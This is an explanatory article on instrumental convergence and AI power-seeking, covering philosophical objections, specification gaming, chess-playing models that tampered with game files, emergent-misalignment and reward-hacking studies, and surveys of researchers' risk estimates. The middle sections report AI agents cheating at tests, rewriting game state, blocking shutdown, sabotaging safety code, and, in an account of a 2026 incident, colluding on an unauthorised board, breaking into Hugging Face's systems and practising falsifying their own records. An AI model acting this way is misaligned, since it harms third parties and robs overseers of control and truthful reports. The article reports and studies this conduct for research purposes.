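| Nine harmless resting states replace the off state | 25% |

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that power can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, because pursuing it has downsides. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather spend his time on other things. Similarly, a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

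Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks whether it would be more likely to choose some acts than others. He finds that the agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

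The preference for later choices that Gallow describes resembles what Turner and colleagues proved, so the two analyses conflict less than their titles suggest. Shutdown removes every later choice, so Gallow's agent would also lean towards staying on in a decision where that is the main difference between the options. Whether a machine would lean this way depends largely on which decisions it faces, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those.

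Philosophers also disagree about whether agents would protect their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper, argues that instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) doesn't require an agent to keep the ends it has. If so, the chess robot could let someone add checkers to its goal without being irrational, and LeCun's plan to correct bad objectives would face less resistance than Omohundro expected.

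David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the fear of takeover needs a much stronger claim than the theorems provide. Agents would have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and it doesn't follow that they would do so just because power would help many of them, or even because they would pursue some of it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly say that countries seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

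The resting states in the table come from an example of Thorstad's. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers could then make agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do, including how it will respond to an off switch.

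The example shows that the count depends on how someone divides the world into states, but not that shutdown would suit most goals. An agent that can act in the world can bring about very different outcomes, and one that is off, or counting sheep, brings about almost none of them. If an agent's goal concerns the world and takes a long time to achieve, staying on will usually help, however someone divides up the states.

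A newer version of the argument, in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), adds that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do if they were rearranged. Thorstad describes an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and everything else at most 2, so it shuts itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on, but this matters only if its designers could easily have produced one of those rearrangements by mistake. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to choose good rewards, though they think this may be hard.

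Thorstad doubts that modern systems would misunderstand their instructions so badly. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, an example from Russell's book. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a language model can recognise what a person means by a careless instruction, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it could act, since describing good behaviour is easier than behaving well under pressure to finish a task.

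*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that stories of instrumental convergence usually assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas humans and other evolved agents don't maximise any single quantity. That helps explain why people who want money don't all rob banks. Zador and LeCun find it comforting that machines did not evolve, but a machine that did not evolve may also lack the competing values that restrain people. However, Thorstad notes that training a system on a single score doesn't necessarily produce one that pursues only that score.

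### What both sides imply about a game program

A chess program does, in a sense, keep its options open. Shannon's formula rewarded mobility, because a player with more moves can usually do more. Chess programs also protect the king, whose loss ends the game, much as Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man avoids the ghosts. Within the game, therefore, instrumental convergence is ordinary good play. It has exceptions there too, since a program will give up its queen, and most of its mobility, if it finds a forced checkmate.

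A game-playing program's goals concern the game, not the computer it runs on. In Pac-Man, "survival" means that the yellow figure on the screen survives, whichever machine runs the program. A chess program's states are positions on a board, and none of them represents the program being unplugged. The program never compares staying on with being shut down, so it can't prefer staying on.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes this objection to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its programmers defined, so more computing power could never lead the program to pursue that goal by other means. If someone taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised if it killed its opponent, but it would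 do so because of abilities it had before it learned chess.

Omohundro and the Utrecht post are describing different machines. He imagined a robot that wants to play chess in the real world, understands that someone can turn it off, and can break into computers. Deep Blue and AlphaGo could do none of this. Three things would have to be added to a game program before his argument applied to it:

- **A model of the world that includes itself.** The program would need to represent the computer it runs on, the people who can switch it off, and the fact that it makes no moves after they do. A better model of the board would not help.
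- **Actions outside the game.** It would need something to do about a threatened shutdown, such as sending a message, copying a file or moving a robot arm. If it can only name legal moves, even a program that foresaw its own shutdown could do nothing about it except through its play.
- **An objective that reaches beyond one game.** A program that cares only about the current game has no reason to care what happens afterwards, like Russell's robot once the coffee has arrived. It would have to value winning future games, or playing as much chess as possible.

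With an objective limited to one game, the risk would last a few hours instead of indefinitely, but it would still exist. If someone tried to switch the program off during a game it was winning, a program with the other two features would have a reason to stop them.

| System | Model includes itself | Actions outside the game | Objective beyond one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | No | No |
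| Omohundro's imagined chess robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent told to win at chess | Partly, from text about computers and AI | Yes, if it can run commands | Depends on its training and instructions |

AlphaGo trained on millions of games, but it was rewarded only for winning each game, not for making sure there would be another. More of the same training would have improved its play at Go and nothing else.

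The table doesn't include playing strength. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable a human, even though its whole world consists of a cup of coffee, a switch and a button. AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in history but had no such reason. To judge whether a program might resist its operators, a spectator would learn more from a list of what it can represent and do than from the score of the match.

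Even a program with all three features would not necessarily seek power. It would also have to find a workable plan, expect the benefits to exceed the drawbacks and risks, and have no other values that outweighed those benefits. The objections of Gallow and Thorstad apply to these further conditions. A language-model agent might decline to interfere with its operators because its developers trained it to accept correction. LeCun said any competent designer would include this kind of safeguard. But developers add it through examples and rewards, not an explicit penalty in a formula, so they can't confirm that it works by reading the objective, as they could with the coffee robot.

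## What AI systems have done when given bounded tasks

Researchers have given AI systems bounded tasks to see whether they keep to the task and, if they don't, whether they try to gain power. These are separate questions, because a system can cheat badly at its task without trying to control anything else.

### The boat that never finished its race

Specification gaming means meeting the literal measure of success in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case involving an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, and the OpenAI team had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the course.

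The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled widely there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

Circling the lagoon can score more points than finishing the course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while one lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds and earns 100. Two minutes of circling would then earn 1,200 points, and the boat could keep circling for more.

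Google DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners case as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping is safe if it rewards progress and subtracts the same amount when that progress is lost. If the boat gained a point for each metre forward along the course and lost one for each metre back, a full circle would earn nothing. The game's targets gave points every time the boat hit them, so the best strategy changed from racing to circling.

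Nothing in the boat's behaviour suggests a will, even though it looks perverse. Training increased the score, as it was meant to, and the agent could only steer a boat within the game.

Clark and Amodei suggested that learning from human demonstrations or human feedback might prevent such behaviour. Developers now use both to train language models, but the problem remains. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This training substantially increased specification gaming, as did letting the models reason for longer. In most of the test environments at least one model rarely cheated, so those tests did not force models to cheat. The study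 could not determine whether the models had learned to cheat from particular exploits that training rewarded, or whether this style of reasoning encourages cheating more generally.

### Chess models that tampered with the game

In early 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI, had language models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. TIME reported that Palisade tested seven models. According to Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February.

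Without any hint from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 11%. Older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried it only when the researchers prompted them to. Even with 200 trials per model, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for o1-preview and 4 for R1, so chance doesn't explain the gap between them.

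To enter their moves, the models had to run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some used this access to alter the stored record of the game in their favour. The researchers also gave them a space to write out their reasoning, and in one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote there that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game."

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by playing by the rules, and it could not have broken them because it could only choose legal moves. TIME called these newer models "less scrupulous" by comparison, but a language model with access to the computer can take many more actions, and nobody has specified which of them count as playing chess.

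The chess models therefore interfered with the system running the game instead of playing within it, which the boat could not do. They still did so to win that game, and the published accounts of the study don't describe them copying themselves, gathering resources or resisting their operators. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers did not think the result meant people should worry about a *Terminator* scenario, but said nobody had yet solved the problem of making agents safe.

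Some readers took the cheating as evidence of a mind. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, Alfaro read TIME's claim that models can develop deceptive strategies without instructions as implying a basic form of consciousness, and rejected that implication. People drew a similar inference from Deep Blue's win in 1997, though they based it on the machine's skill rather than on cheating.

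### Whether bad training spreads

The chess models misbehaved at the task they were given. Training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour might also produce harmful behaviour in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*.

Researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, including what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans.

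Two control copies did not change in this way. One trained on secure code, and the other trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was harming someone who trusted it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow training by looking at its internal activity on the same questions before the training. The training may therefore work, at least in part, by bringing out tendencies the model already had.

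Specification gaming, which researchers call reward hacking when it arises in training, is common, so it matters whether rewarding it has the same effect. The evidence is mixed. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a flawed grading rule. After this training, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies of dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was still 0% misaligned on the study's main measure after training on reward hacking in programming tasks. It did misbehave in some other ways, and an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active. The studies used different models and different examples, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

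In both studies, researchers had prepared the examples of cheating. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let a model discover for itself that cheating was rewarded. Its researchers first gave the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. As with the computer security class, the same behaviour did less damage when the instructions allowed it.

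These studies include both what models said and what they did, and only the actions show what a system does when it has the means. A model can write that AI should rule humans without having a plan or access to anything, and a question about ruling the world invites such answers. Sabotaging code is an action, even in a test, and it is more relevant to rebellion than such a statement because people would rely on that code to catch misbehaving models.

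### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. The tasks are bounded, with a set method and a clear measure of success. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

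The agents got past both limits. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI invited METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their three investigators spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend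 to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 6% used the board. Most of the others probably never found it, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

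Agents used the board largely because the tasks were difficult. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators think that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

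### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to get a passing score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the right flag, which they had worked out by cheating. But some had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many then looked for ways to fool that check or to learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

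METR examined the chains of thought (the text a model writes while working on a problem) of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The counts below overlap because most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
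| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' attempts. This revises the first accounts of the incident, such as Fortune's report in July (2026) that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. METR found that the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

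METR's counts are less reliable than they look. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. That model had also taken part in the attack. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, which left out the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

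The incident is the closest of these cases to the power-seeking that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample wrote about gaining infrastructure or login details, which are useful for many purposes. OpenAI reports that some stopped considering what would help with their own task and instead pursued access and information for what they called the "swarm" or the "collective." Something similar had happened on a small scale in training, when OpenAI asked an agent to post to a test website and make the post show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the machine it was running on to change the time. It received a reward for doing so, which made such behaviour more likely.

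Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their run and lose them their chance of passing, because the results might help the others. One wrote, "We should obey collective." Omohundro's imagined chess robot would have refused, since it could not win any more games once it was switched off. An agent might agree if its aim was for the whole group to pass, or if it treated messages on the board as orders. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, and one of its researchers suggested to METR that this could explain why they followed such requests.

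The agents also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small successful tests of this. Wherever METR found a reason in the transcripts, it was to fool the automatic scorer. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. But the agents did nothing to help people stop the attack. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

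Some agents declined to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The same agent had found and shared the login details that the others used against Hugging Face.

Hundreds of AI agents disobeyed their instructions, worked together in secret and took control of other people's computers. The transcripts describe them trying to pass a test, without the aim directed at people that would make this a robot rebellion. Their attack on the company Hugging Face slowed when most of the agents stopped running and the rest had found nothing useful about the scorer. The case is closer to Norbert Wiener's bottle factory than to Čapek's robots, although Wiener's machine stayed inside the factory and these agents reached outside computers.

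An agent's setup also makes a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it also means that the safe behaviour depended heavily on those additions, which OpenAI had left out of the earlier test.

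### The lesson from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and 10 colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think that much research on misbehaving AI repeats a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, which her trainers took as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded every session and counted the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking over and over for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

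Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to describing the results in words such as "pretending" or "willing", which assume a mind. They consider the risk serious, and say that this is why they want better evidence.

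Summerfield and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers tell a model to solve a series of problems and also to shut itself down partway through. In some of these, the model sometimes blocks the shutdown. They compare this with telling a model to recommend one dessert while also informing it that another is better, a case where nobody would treat wavering as a threat to humanity. The comparison works when the instructions conflict, but less well when researchers have said which one takes priority. In one study they mention, models sometimes blocked the shutdown after researchers explicitly told them not to.

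The criticism doesn't affect the boat. OpenAI measured its score and described its route, and the explanation needs no beliefs or desires.

Summerfield and colleagues raise an objection that partly weakens a study of AI models hacking when told to win at chess. The study counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could simply be a bad one. They still accept that OpenAI's o3 often hacks, because it tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its games, which bad play can't explain. Their figure for DeepSeek R1 is 8%, which is too low to call "often". The study doesn't establish why the models tampered with the games. Researchers could test this by instructing one group to win using legal moves only. If the tampering stopped, the models had probably taken "win" too literally, and if it continued, they were ignoring a clear rule.

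Betley and colleagues used controls, so the complaint about missing controls doesn't apply to their main result, though the complaint about language applies to some descriptions of it. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a tyrant without wanting to imprison anyone. A model that has learned to write like a villain may likewise have no settled wish to rule. This is less reassuring once the model can take actions, because sabotaged code is just as harmful if the model that wrote it was only imitating a villain.

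*Lessons from a Chimp* appeared a year before the Hugging Face incident, and several of its criticisms don't apply to that case. The paper objects to contrived stories that leave a model with one unethical way to reach its goal, but OpenAI had not designed this test to tempt its agents into misconduct. The attack hit a real company, Hugging Face, whose records of the intrusion don't depend on what anyone thinks the agents intended.

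The explanation of the agents' motives is much more open to criticism because it relies on chains of thought. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers dispute how well these reflect the process that produces a model's answers. Chains of thought often omit a hint that has changed the answer. A model trained on a great deal of human writing could also produce words such as "swarm" and "altruistic" without having a common cause with other agents, even though these words make the agents in the transcripts sound like conspirators. The impossible tasks and the messages from other agents also put pressure on each newcomer, much as Nim's trainers did when they prompted him.

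To separate these influences, researchers would have to rerun the same agents with solvable tasks, or without the message board, and count how many still broke the rules. METR could not do this with the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told METR that OpenAI's researchers could not use it either.

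## How researchers' opinion has divided and shifted

AI researchers have never agreed about how dangerous their systems could become. They were already arguing about it in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and they also disagreed about what other researchers believed.

### The dispute of 2016

In September 2016 Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and noted that nobody had developed a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own. The panel included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had warned against mistaking performance for competence, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI.

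The panel was looking ahead only to 2030, so the word "imminent" mattered. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* kept the word in its text, but its headline presented a finding about timing as one about what robots would want. Critics objected to a different passage, in which the panel dismissed the superhuman robots of the movies. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* called it surprising that AI researchers were now claiming that such machines were impossible.

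Etzioni's own view was milder. In a December 2014 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he wrote that the popular dystopian vision was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy." He told Inverse that AlphaGo was a narrow, highly engineered system, but that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 to 100 years.

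In March 2016, the month of the AlphaGo match, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* preserves the wording. Etzioni took a definition of superintelligence from Nick Bostrom, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," and asked when we would achieve it. The 80 Fellows who replied (41%) answered as follows:

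| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Within a decade | 0% |

Etzioni reported the result in an MIT Technology Review article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity." He reasoned that people who expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away did not consider it a threat, because 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

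Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had asked about timing and drawn a conclusion about danger. Two Fellows who expected superintelligence in 40 years would have ticked the same box even if one looked forward to it and the other thought it would probably kill everyone. Russell knew that Etzioni's conclusion didn't follow, because he had taken the poll himself and chosen "more than 25 years." He and Dafoe also noted that the same answers would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

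An earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. One group surveyed was the 100 most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those in this group who replied put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

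Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address the objection that his poll contained no question about danger.

### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times about timing and danger, using nearly the same questions each time. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines the group's term *high-level machine intelligence* as the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The group separately asks when machines will be able to do every occupation.

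| Survey taken | Researchers | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | At least 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The response rate was 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts published the 2024 round only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives its main results. The researchers answered a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

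The 5% for 2016 refers to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. The 2023 and 2024 figures refer to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Neither wording is limited to robot rebellion, so a researcher who expects a government to use AI to enslave everyone, or terrorists to use it to make a plague, should count those outcomes too.

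In 2019, three years after AlphaGo's victory, a different team asked similar questions and found less alarm. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median researcher gave extinction a 2% chance. The team also reached 49 people who had taken the 2016 survey, and that group's expected date for high-level machine intelligence seemed to have moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

The large change came between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date for powerful AI moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, and general-purpose models are the most obvious explanation, although AI Impacts had also begun inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Yet the median estimate of the probability of extinction was still 5% in 2023. Researchers had come to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming much more afraid of it, which supports Dafoe and Russell's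 complaint that a question about timing can't replace one about danger.

The median then doubled to 10% in 2024, but opinion moved towards concern by less than that suggests. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If slightly under half had done so, the pooled median would have been below 10%.

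### What a median hides

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that newspapers reported the 2023 result as researchers believing that AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The median can be 5% even if few researchers hold that belief. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people, since they are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls.

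The wording of the question also affects researchers' forecasts a great deal. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. In 2024 researchers put it 56 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from different kinds of people answering. Most researchers probably have no worked-out forecast and respond to whatever the question brings to mind. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions from 2023 and gets a median of 2073, 26 years later than the date most reports repeated.

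People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed delegates to a conference on artificial general intelligence, 64% replied, compared with 31% across the whole survey, and the delegates typically expected human-level machines sooner than others did. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

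An extreme case comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event began, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so it was not a representative sample of any wider group.

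Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in the group's *FAQ* that nothing similar explains her results. Invitees are told only that the survey is about the future of AI progress, and respondents are paid. In 2023, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed campaigners can't have produced that figure.

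This deals well with one kind of bias, but it can't show what the 85% who never replied would have said. An estimate from someone who has hardly thought about a question is also weak evidence about the answer. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Tool or agent

The reasons researchers disagree are harder to establish than the extent of their disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Their answers formed two clusters.

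One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wants researchers to worry about catastrophe. The first view is close to Arthur Samuel's in 1960, and the second is close to Stephen Omohundro's in 2008.

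The researchers surveyed were divided over whether AI could be controlled, and neither side had a clear majority. Of the sample, 51% expected AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and 35% thought people could always turn AIs off. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks were overstated.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, because the remaining 16% knew at least a little about it and some of the 63% had heard the name.

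Respondents who knew such terms worried more, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the numbers are too small to support this strongly. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% believed that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 of the 111 respondents (21%) knew the term, so the difference amounts to two or three people. Knowing the term had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

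The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field partly tested this by randomly assigning participants to read a passage from one of three warnings about technology or from an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the small changes could have been due to chance. A single short passage teaches only a little, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect it to have some effect.

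### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as signatories. Their support made it clear that people within the field were concerned, as well as outsiders. The statement gave no probability or date and did not describe how extinction would happen, so people with very different fears could sign it.

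Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, says that the people predicting catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, as attention went to AI's economic effects. According to the report, their fears came back because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and other developers then made similar disclosures.

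In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several estimates that others gave afterwards. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

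Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

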